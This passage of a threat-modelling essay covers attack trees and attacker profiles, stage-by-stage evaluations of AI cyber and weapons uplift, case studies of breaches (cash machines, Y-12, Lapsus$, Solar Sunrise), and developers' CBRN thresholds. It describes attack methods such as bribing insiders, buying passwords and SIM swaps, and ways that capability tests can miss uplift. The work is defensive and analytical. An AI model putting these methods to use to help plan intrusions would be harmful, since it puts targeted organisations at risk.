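The insider can afford (a) even at the original price. To test this, the company should give the red team a working password at the start. Otherwise, the testers will spend time and money on a step the insider can skip.

The cheapest attack may not be the most promising one. Suppose that a bought password works half the time and an attempt on the second check succeeds 20% of the time. If these are independent, (a) succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If bribery has a 30% chance and the search for a flaw 5%, the root value is 0.3, from bribery. An outsider with $25,000 could try both (a) and (b), and at least one would work with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37. The maximum rule misses this because it follows a single path. (Many separate weak attackers can add up in a similar way.)

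Some attacks are affordable but not worth the money. Lenin, Willemson and Sari, in *Attacker profiling in quantitative security assessment based on attack trees*, use a model in which attackers maximise

expected outcome = (chance of success) × (profit) − (expenses)

At the original prices, (a) is profitable on average for an outsider only if the file is worth more than $3,000 / 0.1 = $30,000, and bribery only if it is worth more than about $67,000. An analyst worried about thieves could drop the unprofitable branches, but this would be a mistake with an attacker who wants revenge or publicity.

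The company can also use the tree to compare defences. If it makes the second check so strong that passing it costs $50,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $20,000, because outsiders would switch to bribery. In Schneier's safe example, raising the salary of the person who knows the combination increases the cost of a bribe from $20,000 to $80,000. The cheapest attack without special equipment then costs $60,000, because the attacker can presumably hire thugs to threaten that person.

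In larger trees, removing branches can leave in attacks that the attacker can't afford. Suppose an attack requires a password and a login code, and each is available from one seller for $1,000 and from another for $2,000. An attacker with $2,500 can afford any single purchase, and the cheapest complete attack costs $2,000, so the analyst finds no node to remove. Yet only one of the four combinations is affordable, since two cost $3,000 and the other costs $4,000. Mauw and Oostdijk state a condition under which removing nodes should give the same result as filtering complete attacks. A spending limit meets their condition, but the two methods give different results in this example. The error is fairly harmless because removing nodes this way never excludes an affordable attack. The analyst can get an exact list by unfolding the tree into complete attacks and comparing each total with the budget.

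### Where the method fails

The most serious failure is a missing branch. The company's tree has no entry for a backup copy on an unprotected server, or for a caller who poses as a colleague and asks for the file. Adding a branch can lower the minimum cost at the root but never raise it. So even if every price is right, $3,000 is only an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack, and the test list may be empty only because the analyst overlooked a cheap attack.

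Schneier admits that analysts can forget attacks. He recommends giving the tree to someone else to extend, and repeating this over several months if necessary. Shostack (2014), in the threat modelling textbook chapter *Attack Trees*, suggests asking at every node whether there is another way it could happen, and checking the tree against published lists of attacks. He also advises marking ruled-out nodes instead of deleting them, so that later readers can see that someone considered them and testers can check whether the attacks are really impossible. In the worked example, the company could keep (a) in the tree, marked "$500 over budget", and spend an afternoon checking the price.

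Like RAND's feasibility scores, leaf values go out of date as attacks get easier or defences improve. A deeper problem, raised in *TRESPASS* by Pieters, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, is that estimates of time, cost or likelihood mix properties of the system with properties of the attacker. An analyst who writes "three days" next to a leaf could mean that the lock is good or that the imagined burglar is slow. If the analyst later considers a more skilled burglar, it is unclear how to change the number.

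Lenin and colleagues model the attack and the attacker separately. Each leaf of the tree has a cost, a difficulty and a minimum time, and each attacker profile has a budget, a skill level and available time. An attack stays in the analysis if the budget covers the total cost and the attacker has enough skill and time for each step. The analyst can run several profiles against one tree. This is useful, but skill and money aren't really separate, because a low-skilled attacker with $1 million could hire an expert. The model would still exclude any attack with a difficult step for that attacker.

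O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an excerpt from a book on server security, describes a tree whose costs all assume that the attacker hires other people. An analyst who estimates costs this way has already included the price of skill, and shouldn't also remove difficult leaves because the attacker lacks skill. But some skills are hard to buy, because a criminal may be unable to find a specialist who will take the job or to tell a good one from a fraud. A separate skill check makes sense for steps that require those skills.

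Prices for hired help can be far too high for an attacker who already has what the help would provide. O'Reilly notes that a skilled attacker might do the work personally, in which case time estimates could be more useful than prices. The prices are also too high for a state that can reuse a software flaw, as in RAND's Chrome example, and for an insider who already has a password. Each leaf should therefore be priced for a given attacker, counting only what that attacker still has to spend. Otherwise, a budget limit would wrongly remove (c) for an agency team that has only $2,500 left this month but already has a suitable flaw.

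Steps can also depend on each other. Suppose the seller got the password by taking over the employee's phone, and the second check sends a code to that same phone. The chance of passing the check after buying a working password might then be 90% instead of 20%, so (a) would succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 instead of 0.1. The cost could also fall, since one payment may cover both steps. Mauw and Oostdijk's definition counts a leaf twice if an attack includes it twice, so the total cost would include a tool's price twice even if the attacker buys it once and uses it in two places.

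Spending more on a step can also make it more likely to succeed. Pieters and Davarynejad, in *Calculating Adversarial Risk from Attack Trees*, criticise earlier methods for treating cost and probability as independent. In the worked example, a $20,000 bribe has a 30% chance of success, but a $40,000 bribe would presumably do better. A single price for bribery leaves out how reliable the attack has to be.

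An analyst can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong attacker by running many attacker profiles instead of one. *Attacker-Parametrised Attack Graphs*, by Janse van Rensburg, Nurse and Goldsmith, proposes using different profiles to generate a set of attack graphs, which represent paths through a computer network. The paper argues that this avoids the downsides of focusing only on known and expected attackers. Using many profiles helps when the analyst has misjudged an attacker's budget, but a path nobody thought of, such as one through an unprotected backup, will be missing for every attacker.

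### Testing AI models stage by stage

AI evaluators apply similar reasoning when they divide an attack into stages and test whether a model helps with the stage that seems to hold a given attacker back. A sequence of necessary stages is an AND node whose parts must happen in order. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that developers list the steps of a cyberattack in order, state the tools, skills and resources it requires, and specify how capable the attackers are, from novices to advanced groups.

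The most detailed version is Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). It draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selects seven representative kinds of attack, such as phishing. It then divides attacks into seven stages, following an established model of how cyberattacks progress, and looks for the bottlenecks.

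To find out which stages are expensive, the researchers recruited ten of Google's offensive security experts and chose 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts estimated how many working days and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers converted days into dollars using a salary of $500,000. They counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

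| Stage | Attacks where it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization (preparing the tools) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery (getting them to the target) | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation (using a weakness) | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation (gaining a lasting foothold) | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control (directing the tools remotely) | 3 | 6.4% |
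| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 17.6% |

Much of the last stage's share comes from SolarWinds, and excluding that attack lowers the average to 11%. Only one or two experts made the initial estimates for each attack, although a second expert always gave feedback. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

The bottlenecks also apply to one kind of attacker, a well-paid professional who starts without the tools. If a criminal group already had suitable tools, weaponization would cost it nothing. Based on the average shares, exploitation would then rise from about 10% to 15% of the group's total cost, and delivery from 8% to 13%, making both bottlenecks. A novice might face different bottlenecks again, because some stages that take a professional a few days could be impossible for a novice.

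Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main risk from advanced AI in this area is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to take a lot of money, time or skill. How much this helps an attacker depends on what they lack. Costs add up across the stages, so if AI made weaponization free, an attack with the average split of costs between stages would still cost about 64% of the original amount. An attacker with half the original amount still couldn't afford it.

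The skill an attack requires is the highest level required by any of its stages, so removing one obstacle can make a large difference. Suppose an attack has three stages that require skill levels 2, 5 and 3. An attacker at level 3 is stuck only at the second stage, so a model that can do that stage makes the whole attack possible. An attacker at level 2 also needs help with the third stage, so the same attack has different bottlenecks for different attackers.

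This logic underlies what Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls bottleneck assessments, which test whether a model has specific abilities that experts believe would remove a barrier to severe harm. For example, if experts think novices lack the laboratory skills for a biological attack, evaluators test whether the model can guide novices through laboratory work. If it can't, the developer may conclude that the model's risk is low enough even without safeguards.

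One failed stage is enough for this conclusion only if every workable branch passes through a stage that the attacker still can't complete with the model's help. In the file example, evaluators might show that a model is useless for passing the second login check. That wouldn't show whether the model could help an attacker write a persuasive offer to an employee. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that experts may pick the wrong bottleneck, and that a model that fails the test could still help in ways that nobody evaluated.

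Evaluators also have to decide how well a model must do before they treat the barrier as gone. One option in the 2025 report is to compare a novice using the model with a human expert. If the novice performs well below the expert on key tasks, evaluators can take this as evidence that the barrier remains. The report states that this assumes people well below expert level don't pose enough risk to worry about. That seems reasonable when only an expert can do a task properly, but less so when repeated clumsy attempts can eventually succeed.

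For cyberattacks, the 2026 report lists five abilities to test:

- planning an attack
- discovering a new, unknown flaw and a way to exploit it
- developing complex malware
- gaining further privileges inside a system
- carrying out a whole attack on a well-defended target without human help

Evaluators should ask whether the model performs these tasks significantly better than other available resources. The report warns against judging the abilities in isolation and recommends basing decisions on several evaluations.

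The attacker in these tests usually has little skill. According to the 2026 report, developers' capability thresholds for cyberattacks mostly concern help for non-experts and attacks AI carries out by itself, and they generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups. Amazon and Microsoft are partial exceptions. Amazon's threshold refers to a "moderately skilled actor", and Microsoft's highest level includes a model that enables a well-resourced expert to use new strategies against hardened targets. The report says advanced groups may get less immediate value from AI but may also be the most capable of causing great harm. A test built around a novice's bottleneck could easily miss what helps these groups, because they may already have the malware and the experts, and may gain most from a model that studies a thousand targets at once.

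Bottleneck results can go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because they depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. The 2025 report notes that a model may fail with today's tools and pass with tools released later. It suggests leaving a safety margin or treating results as valid for a limited time. New models can make old results obsolete even faster. Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at tasks such as avoiding detection, but in only about 6% of attempts to exploit vulnerabilities. Those scores are now largely out of date, and a tree that still used them would badly underestimate what attackers can get from AI.

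Testing one model at a time can also show a bottleneck that an attacker with access to several models wouldn't face. Suppose one model is good at generating ideas but bad at carrying them out, and another has the opposite strengths. Each fails at a necessary stage, so each passes its safety assessment, but an attacker could use the first model to generate ideas and the second to carry them out. To account for this, evaluators would have to rate each stage by the best help the attacker could get from any model they can use.

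Developers can avoid relying on a guess about the bottleneck by simulating a large part of the attack from start to finish, with and without the model. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a threat simulation assessment and considers it the most realistic method. It is also extremely resource-intensive, and legal and safety limits often force evaluators to substitute harmless steps for the dangerous ones. The setup can also make the task too easy by giving participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would first have to obtain.

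## Security failures in which a dismissed class of attacker succeeded

An analyst who removes a branch from an attack tree, or leaves a class of attacker out of a threat model, is predicting that no attack of that kind will succeed. Some of these predictions have failed badly enough that investigators published the details, as with thefts from British cash machines, a break-in at a US nuclear weapons plant, and a series of hacks by a group that included teenagers. In a fourth case, the 1998 intrusions into Pentagon computers, officials made the opposite error by suspecting a state when the intruders were teenagers.

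The claim that defenders dismissed an attacker needs evidence from before the attack, because it is easy to make afterward. A design goal or an earlier test, for example, might show that they had ruled out this kind of attacker or planned only for another kind. The four cases differ a lot in how much of this evidence exists.

### Cash machines built to resist codebreakers

In 1992, hundreds of customers sued British banks and building societies to recover money they had lost through cash machines. The plaintiffs hired Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, who interviewed criminals and former bank employees and analysed victims' statements to find out how thieves took the money. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), he concluded that the industry's threat model was "completely wrong".

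The designers had assumed that criminals would have the skills of a government agency that intercepts and decodes other countries' communications. Companies had brought in their cryptographic expertise from the government sector, and Anderson thinks the military's assumptions came with it. The designers therefore concentrated on keeping PINs secret, and in particular on protecting the encryption key from which a bank calculates its customers' PINs, because anyone who obtained it could forge a card for any account.

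Most of the thieves Anderson found didn't need to break any codes. A bank clerk in Hastings issued an extra card for a customer's account and stole £8,600 in 43 equal withdrawals. The bank did not believe the customer and identified the thief only because the clerk confessed. In Scotland, a maintenance engineer fitted a cash machine with a small computer that recorded account numbers and PINs. Two outsiders in Winchester watched people type their PINs and copied the account numbers from discarded receipts. Another bank had kept thefts low by requiring two employees to jointly control unissued cards and PINs. When it dropped this rule to save money, its losses increased tenfold.

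Anderson also listed the weaknesses in encryption products that had most worried the industry. Only two of the listed cases had led to losses, and Anderson thought both could just as easily count as mistakes by the people who set up the systems.

It is less clear how common theft by staff was. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 employees that issued cards through its branches might expect about two such thefts every working day. He seems to have based this on the roughly 1% of staff that banks dismissed each year for disciplinary reasons, which would be 500 people, or about two per working day. The figure may be too high because not all of them would have stolen cards, but it also leaves out thieves whom the bank never caught.

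The designers originally aimed to ensure that nobody could commit systematic fraud unless at least two members of bank staff colluded, but they dismissed the possibility that banks would run the system badly. For example, two bank officials were supposed to enter separate halves of a key into each cash machine. In practice, branch managers were happy to give both halves to the maintenance engineer, because they disliked standing around while someone serviced the machine. A dishonest engineer could therefore have committed such fraud alone.

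The banks went further than the designers and denied that their own staff or systems could be responsible. English banks argued that a computer security problem would produce disputed withdrawals all over the country. Since most of the disputed withdrawals happened near the customer's home or workplace, the banks concluded that customers had been careless with their cards. But a clerk who steals from a local customer will probably use a local machine too, so the pattern was also consistent with theft by bank staff.

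In June 1992, a British minister claimed that errors affected at most two of the three million cash machine transactions made each day, or 1 in 1.5 million. Under pressure from the litigation, the official estimate rose in steps to 1 in 34,000, about 44 times as high. Anderson guessed that the rate was 1 in 10,000.

The banks were slow to fix even simple problems. Thieves had used the receipt trick against a New York bank several years before the Winchester case. The bank most affected in Winchester did not stop printing full account numbers on receipts until mid-1992, after Anderson repeated the fraud on television, and another bank was still printing them in 1993. American banks had a stronger incentive to investigate, because regulators made them refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer was committing fraud. Anderson credits this rule with encouraging banks to use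 cameras and encryption. A British bank that blamed the customer avoided the loss but learned nothing about who had taken the money.

Anderson was working for one side in a lawsuit, withheld some material for legal reasons, and gave no breakdown of losses by type of thief. The claim that most fraud came from errors and bad management therefore rests on a collection of cases. It got some support from outside banking when a senior scientist at the US National Security Agency told a workshop in 1993 that the vast majority of security failures happen in the details of implementation.

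Codebreaking was a real threat to banks. A Canadian study estimated that breaking one of the keys that banks used to communicate with each other would take about £30,000 of specialist computer time, an amount organised criminals could afford. The designers were right to defend against this, but they wrongly assumed that a system that could resist a signals agency would also resist a clerk, who had access that the agency lacked.

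### Three activists at a nuclear weapons plant

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 fiscal year. Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through three fences, reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium, defaced it and beat on its outer wall with a hammer. Oak Ridge Today (2012) named them as Greg Boertje-Obed, Megan Rice and Michael Walli. One was 82, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by POGO, a group that monitors the US government.

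The main public account is *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), by the US Department of Energy's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. It shows that the alarms went off and the guards failed to respond properly. One officer checked the area with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and did not notice the activists on the screen. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.

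Officers who heard the hammering assumed it came from maintenance workers, who they said often came at night without warning. Site officials said such work went through an established approval process, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two accounts. The first officer to reach the scene stayed in the patrol car for a while to answer a phone call, and noticed the activists only when they walked up and "surrendered".

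A fixed camera covering the place where the activists entered had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 classified its cameras as "security significant" rather than "critical", so it could delay repairs. Pantex, another nuclear weapons site, classified its cameras as critical. When equipment at Y-12 failed, the site sent an officer to look instead. A senior security official told the inspectors that false alarms and overuse of such substitutes may have made the guards complacent.

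Nuclear sites plan against a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers they must be able to stop. The inspector general did not publish the one for Y-12, so it is hard to say which attackers the site had planned for, but its gun ports, armoured vehicles and tactical response teams suggest that it expected an armed assault. ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014) describes a 110-page internal review that reached similar conclusions about the causes, but officials had heavily redacted it before release.

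The public record of the Y-12 break-in shows that guards explained away the signs of an intruder. They might have done the same if the intruders had been terrorists. The record doesn't support the common description of the break-in as a failure to take peaceful activists seriously. The inspector general found no decision before the break-in to ignore protesters, and the guards' procedures required them to assess every alarm, whoever might have caused it.

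The break-in provides little evidence about whether anyone could have stolen uranium, because the activists did not get into the building, as terrorists would have had to. The government had cancelled plans for an additional barrier outside it. One official defended this decision by citing the building's own security features, while others said the reason was money.

In May 2012, a DOE office concluded that Y-12's security systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders. Two months later, the alarms did detect intruders. The inspector general did not disagree with the office's conclusion, but pointed out that the assessment covered only the alarm system. It therefore could not show whether the guards would respond.

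Tests of the guards were not very reliable either. In 2004, the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that two guards had seen computer simulations of four test scenarios in advance, and that it had heard of similar problems going back to the mid-1980s. After the 2012 break-in, the office reported that an inspector had found evidence in a guard official's patrol vehicle that the next day's test had leaked, and officials had to rewrite the test. Guards who know the scenario in advance face a much weaker attacker than the one the test is supposed to imitate.

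Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within a day of the break-in. It also repaired equipment and began adding fortifications. Separate contractors had been responsible for the guards and the physical security systems, and the government put both under one contractor. The guard contractor cancelled a plan to cut 70 jobs.

Later reforms went less well. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Y-12, started and then abandoned an inspection programme. The administration also reorganised its headquarters security office twice without first deciding on a clear plan. A new security system at Y-12 kept some of the old sensors and alarm wiring cabinets, and the DOE Office of Inspector General (2015) found that the resulting incompatibilities significantly increased false and nuisance alarms. Such alarms may have made the guards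 complacent in the first place.

### How Lapsus$ bought its way in

Lapsus$ was a loosely organised hacking group with eight to ten known members in April 2022, based mainly in the UK and Brazil. Several members were minors. In late 2021 and 2022, the group attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies, stole source code and demanded payments. In one attack, it deleted a government database of COVID-19 vaccination records.

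The fullest study of these attacks is *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private security experts. Because Lapsus$ shared members and methods with other groups, the Board often could not tell which group was responsible for an attack, so many of its findings apply to all of these groups.

Security researchers told the Board they had seen no use of previously unknown software flaws. Instead, the attackers often paid for access. They bought stolen passwords from criminal brokers, and the Board found that someone with little skill could start such an attack for a few thousand dollars. Lapsus$ also advertised for insiders willing to help, offering phone company employees up to $20,000 a week to carry out SIM swaps, which transfer a victim's phone number to a device the attacker controls.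 The attacker then receives the login codes that companies send to the victim by text message.

The Board heard of shop employees at phone companies who did SIM swaps for $500 to $1,000. RAND's experts estimated that an operation with a budget of up to $10,000 had at most a 20% chance of getting closer to a company's model weights by bribing an employee. RAND was considering an average technology company's own staff, so the two findings are compatible. An attacker who can't afford to bribe a researcher may still be able to bribe a phone shop employee who can redirect the researcher's login codes.

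An analyst pricing an attack tree could easily miss this. In the earlier example of the confidential file, the attack became affordable once the price of passing the second login check fell to $1,000. If the check relies on text messages, a SIM swap at that price would be enough. The company might see no change in its own security, because the weakness is at the phone carrier.

The attackers also got in through companies that worked for their targets. In January 2022, one of them compromised the computer of a customer support contractor at an outsourcing firm. This gave the attacker access to the internal tools of a service provider that used the firm, but the attacker was really after the provider's customers. A red team hired by one of those customers to attack only its own network would never have tried the contractor's computer.

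It is unclear whether the victims had dismissed attackers like Lapsus$. The Board contrasts the group with the states and large ransomware gangs that get most of the headlines, but it did not publish any victim's threat model. One security researcher told the Board that organisations commonly give too little priority to threats from juveniles, but that is one person's opinion. There is better evidence that organisations overlooked outsourcing firms, since some that spoke to the Board had not previously included these firms in their risk management. But a criminal gang or a state could also have got in through an outsourcing firm, so this oversight does not show that the organisations had dismissed attackers like Lapsus$.

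Some members of Lapsus$ were teenagers, but the Board described attackers who combined simple methods with advanced technical knowledge and had a "remarkable understanding" of their targets' businesses. In at least one case, though, attackers publicly announced their access while still stealing data, and the victim cut them off.

Organisations with mature, layered defences resisted best, either stopping the attacks or recovering quickly. They used login methods that do not depend on text messages, monitored accounts for suspicious activity, and had rehearsed their response to an attack. Some gave their response teams a separate communication channel, which helped because the attackers sometimes joined the victim's internal discussions. Extra protections also stopped Lapsus$ when it tried to take over mobile phone accounts belonging to FBI and Defense Department staff.

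Layered defenses may have helped partly because many of the layers work even when defenders misjudge the attacker. An alert for unusual account activity can catch a teenager with a stolen password, a bribed employee or a spy. A hardware login key makes a SIM swap useless, no matter who is behind the swap.

However, the Board did not measure how much the layers helped. It gave no count of organisations with and without them. It chose which victims to approach partly from what they had already disclosed publicly, and some refused to take part. It may never have heard of companies that quietly stopped an attack. The reasoning may also be circular, since people are more likely to call a company's defences mature once they know the company did well.

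After the attacks, victims introduced hardware login keys, stopped letting employees approve logins with a single tap, and checked people's identities by video before resetting their access. Some stopped using outsourcing firms, while others kept them but struggled to verify that the firms' security was good enough.

In March 2022, police arrested seven people in London, but the group announced its return within days and published more stolen data. It became inactive after September, and the FBI thought the arrests were probably the reason.

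### Solar Sunrise and the state that wasn't there

In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified US Defense Department systems. The investigation became known as Solar Sunrise. According to the National Security Archive (2023), which publishes declassified documents, officials suspected Iraq because the United States was sending about 2,000 marines to the Persian Gulf and seemed close to military action. Investigators also traced some of the activity to an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq. The scale and timing of the intrusions had caused major concern at the Defense Department, according to an FBI memo from the time.

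Officials had recently practised for a much more dangerous attacker. The department's 1997 exercise, Eligible Receiver, combined cyberattacks with mock terrorist attacks, hostage-taking and special operations raids, according to the National Security Archive (2018). The real intruders were two 16-year-olds in California, with guidance from an older teenager in Israel. They used a known flaw in a widely used operating system.

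In *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998), a Defense Department news story, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre recalled that after about a week officials thought the intruders were "probably hackers", but the overseas connection left them unsure. He also said that people had been trying to get into the department's computers for years because they thought it was fun. So officials had not dismissed amateurs, and their suspicion of Iraq weakened well before the arrests. This account is less dramatic than some retellings, in which the Pentagon was convinced that it was at war with Iraq.

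Suspecting Iraq may have been reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile state is behind 1 in 100 series of intrusions like this one, and that the timing and the Gulf connection are 20 times more likely if Iraq is responsible than if it is not. The odds of a state attack then rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. That would be enough to justify a crisis team and 24-hour shifts, which the department organised, but far too little to justify retaliation. Whether planning for a stronger attacker is a mistake depends on what the defender does as a result.

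The connection to the Gulf was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Hackers can route their activity through other people's computers, so the traffic's passage through the provider in the Emirates did not establish who had sent it. In a later briefing, the Department of Defense acknowledged that it is very difficult to identify who is behind an attack.

A centre at the FBI to coordinate investigations of attacks on critical infrastructure started work in February 1998, while the intrusions were still going on, and a presidential directive formally established it in May. By October 1999 it had 79 FBI employees and 28 people from other agencies. The military also told its system administrators to install the missing security updates, which would help against both teenagers and states.

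After Solar Sunrise, officials asked what a sophisticated attacker could do if teenagers could get this far. The Cyber Safety Review Board asked nearly the same question about Lapsus$ 25 years later. It is fair to infer that a stronger attacker could also succeed when it can use the same route, as a state could have done with the flaw the teenagers used. But a clerk's success at issuing an extra cash machine card does not show that a foreign codebreaker could do the same.

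### Why these attackers got through

The cases have different causes, and a test that would have found one weakness could easily have missed another:

| Cause | Example | Test that would miss it | Test more likely to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker was strong in a way the defenders had not ranked | A clerk could issue extra cards | Outside experts attack the encryption | A tester starts with a clerk's normal access |
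| The attacker bought what it lacked | Lapsus$ paid for passwords and SIM swaps | Testers use only their own skills | Testers receive whatever the attacker's budget could buy |
| The attacker entered through a third party | A contractor's computer gave access to a service provider's tools | Testers may attack only the company's own network | The test includes contractors who have access |
| Someone explained the alarm away | Guards took hammering for maintenance | Inspectors check that the alarm goes off | An unannounced test continues until the guards respond |

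The activists at Y-12 were also apparently willing to be arrested, a strength that many rankings of attackers leave out. They could make a lot of noise and did not need an escape plan, whereas a thief would have had to get away with the uranium and a spy would have wanted to go unnoticed. Defences that rely on the threat of prison would have had little effect on the activists.

Lapsus$ could use the skills and access of anyone it could pay, though defenders often describe an attacker by the skills of its members. A company can include such purchases in a test without paying criminals. If stolen passwords cost less than the assumed attacker's budget, the company can give its red team a password and deduct the price from that budget. It needs to keep the prices up to date, and it should count anything else the attacker could buy or rent, including help from an AI system.

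Contractors are harder to test because a company usually can't authorise an attack on another firm, and the Board found that most contracts did not clearly state who was responsible for security. A red team could at least start with the access a compromised contractor would have. This would show how far an attacker could get, though not how hard it is to compromise the contractor.

Planning for a different attacker would not have solved the problem of the ignored alarms. Suppose that only 1 in 10,000 alarms at a site comes from a real intruder. A guard who assumes that every alarm is false will be right 9,999 times out of 10,000, and that experience will seem to support the assumption. British banks were in a similar position if most complaints came from mistaken customers. In both cases, the defenders needed a way to investigate warnings regardless of how plausible an attack seemed to the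 person who received them.

### How often does dismissing an attacker go wrong?

These cases can't be used to answer this question, because people chose to study them after something had gone wrong. Many other organisations might have ignored the same attackers without harm, and nobody would have written a report about them.

Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 companies dismiss a certain class of attacker and the other 1,000 plan for it. If planning makes no difference and the attacker breaches 1% of each group, it will breach 90 companies that dismissed it and 10 that planned for it. Someone who studied only the breaches would find that 90% of the victims had dismissed the attacker. That figure would only reflect how common dismissal was, even though it would look like strong evidence against dismissal.

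Now suppose that planning reduces the breach rate from 1% to 0.2%. Companies that dismissed the attacker would then have 90 breaches and companies that planned for it would have 2, so the first group would make up about 98% of victims. A collection of case histories would therefore look similar whether planning was useless or prevented four-fifths of breaches. To tell the difference, a researcher would need to know how many companies in each group were never breached.

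Case histories also overrepresent attackers who get noticed. The activists wrote on a building and waited for the guards, Lapsus$ announced its attacks to tens of thousands of followers, and the clerk in Hastings confessed. A spy who copied the same files as Lapsus$ and told nobody would probably not appear in any public report, and RAND's experts said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about never became public. These cases therefore do not show that teenagers and clerks are more dangerous than states.

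Hindsight makes the defenders look worse. Every organisation leaves some attackers out of its plans because it doesn't have the resources to defend against all of them. After a breach, investigators know which omission mattered, and it can seem obvious that the organisation should have addressed it. They rarely ask how many other omissions looked equally serious beforehand and turned out to be harmless.

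Better reporting would help with some of these problems. Anderson wanted computer security to learn from aviation, where investigators study every crash and manufacturers also hear about smaller incidents. Some victims had refused to help the Cyber Safety Review Board. The US administration recommended that Congress give the Board a limited power to demand information, and the Board hoped Congress would act quickly. This power would get information from more victims, but researchers would still have to find the companies that dismissed the same attackers and were never breached.

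## Novices and experts in tests of weapons-related misuse

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whose attempts to build a weapon worry it most, without waiting for case histories to settle the question. Developers usually record this decision in their capability thresholds. Most thresholds describe a person and the harm that person could do with the model's help, although in principle a threshold describes what a model can do.

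Most tests of weapons-related misuse assume an attacker with little training. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares several developers' frameworks. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Amazon's refers to a "non-subject matter expert" and OpenAI's to "novice actors". Google's limits the attacker's resources rather than their expertise, so the attacker could be a chemist with a doctorate and very little money.

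### Anthropic's two attackers

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the known-weapons threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate STEM degree as an example of a basic technical background.

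A model crosses the novel-weapons threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic imagines a skilled team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. With the model, this team could do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

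Anthropic has changed this skilled attacker more than once. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. By April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* referred to "threat actors", with moderately resourced, expert-backed teams as an example. The current wording dates from 26 May 2026:

| | April 2026 | Since 26 May 2026 |
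|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist |
| What the model must do | Significantly help | Functionally replace the specialist |
| Potential damage | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse |

Suppose a model halves the time a skilled team needs to develop a weapon, but can't replace the specialist the team lacks. This would presumably count as significant help under the April wording if the weapon was destructive enough, but it doesn't count under the May wording.

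In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and therefore weakens the policy. According to thezvi, the threshold is based on the assumption that the missing specialist is the only bottleneck that matters, which is false if some workable route to a weapon doesn't need that specialist. The blogger also points out that Anthropic calls the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published two days later.

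"Revision" seems the better word, but "strictly harder" goes too far, because Anthropic also lowered the damage requirement. A model that replaced a specialist in developing a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one. The criticism is much stronger where it concerns the attacker.

The wording may already have affected a verdict. Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, concluded that it had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That is close to the April definition, though whether the model would have crossed the old threshold depends on how destructive the weapons could be. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again judged, "with some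 uncertainty", that the model had the known-weapons capability but not the novel-weapons one.

These verdicts affect which safety measures Anthropic recommends. At the known-weapons threshold, it recommends that developers show that individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. At the novel-weapons threshold, it recommends protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, with security roughly at RAND's SL4. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. For novel weapons, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model.

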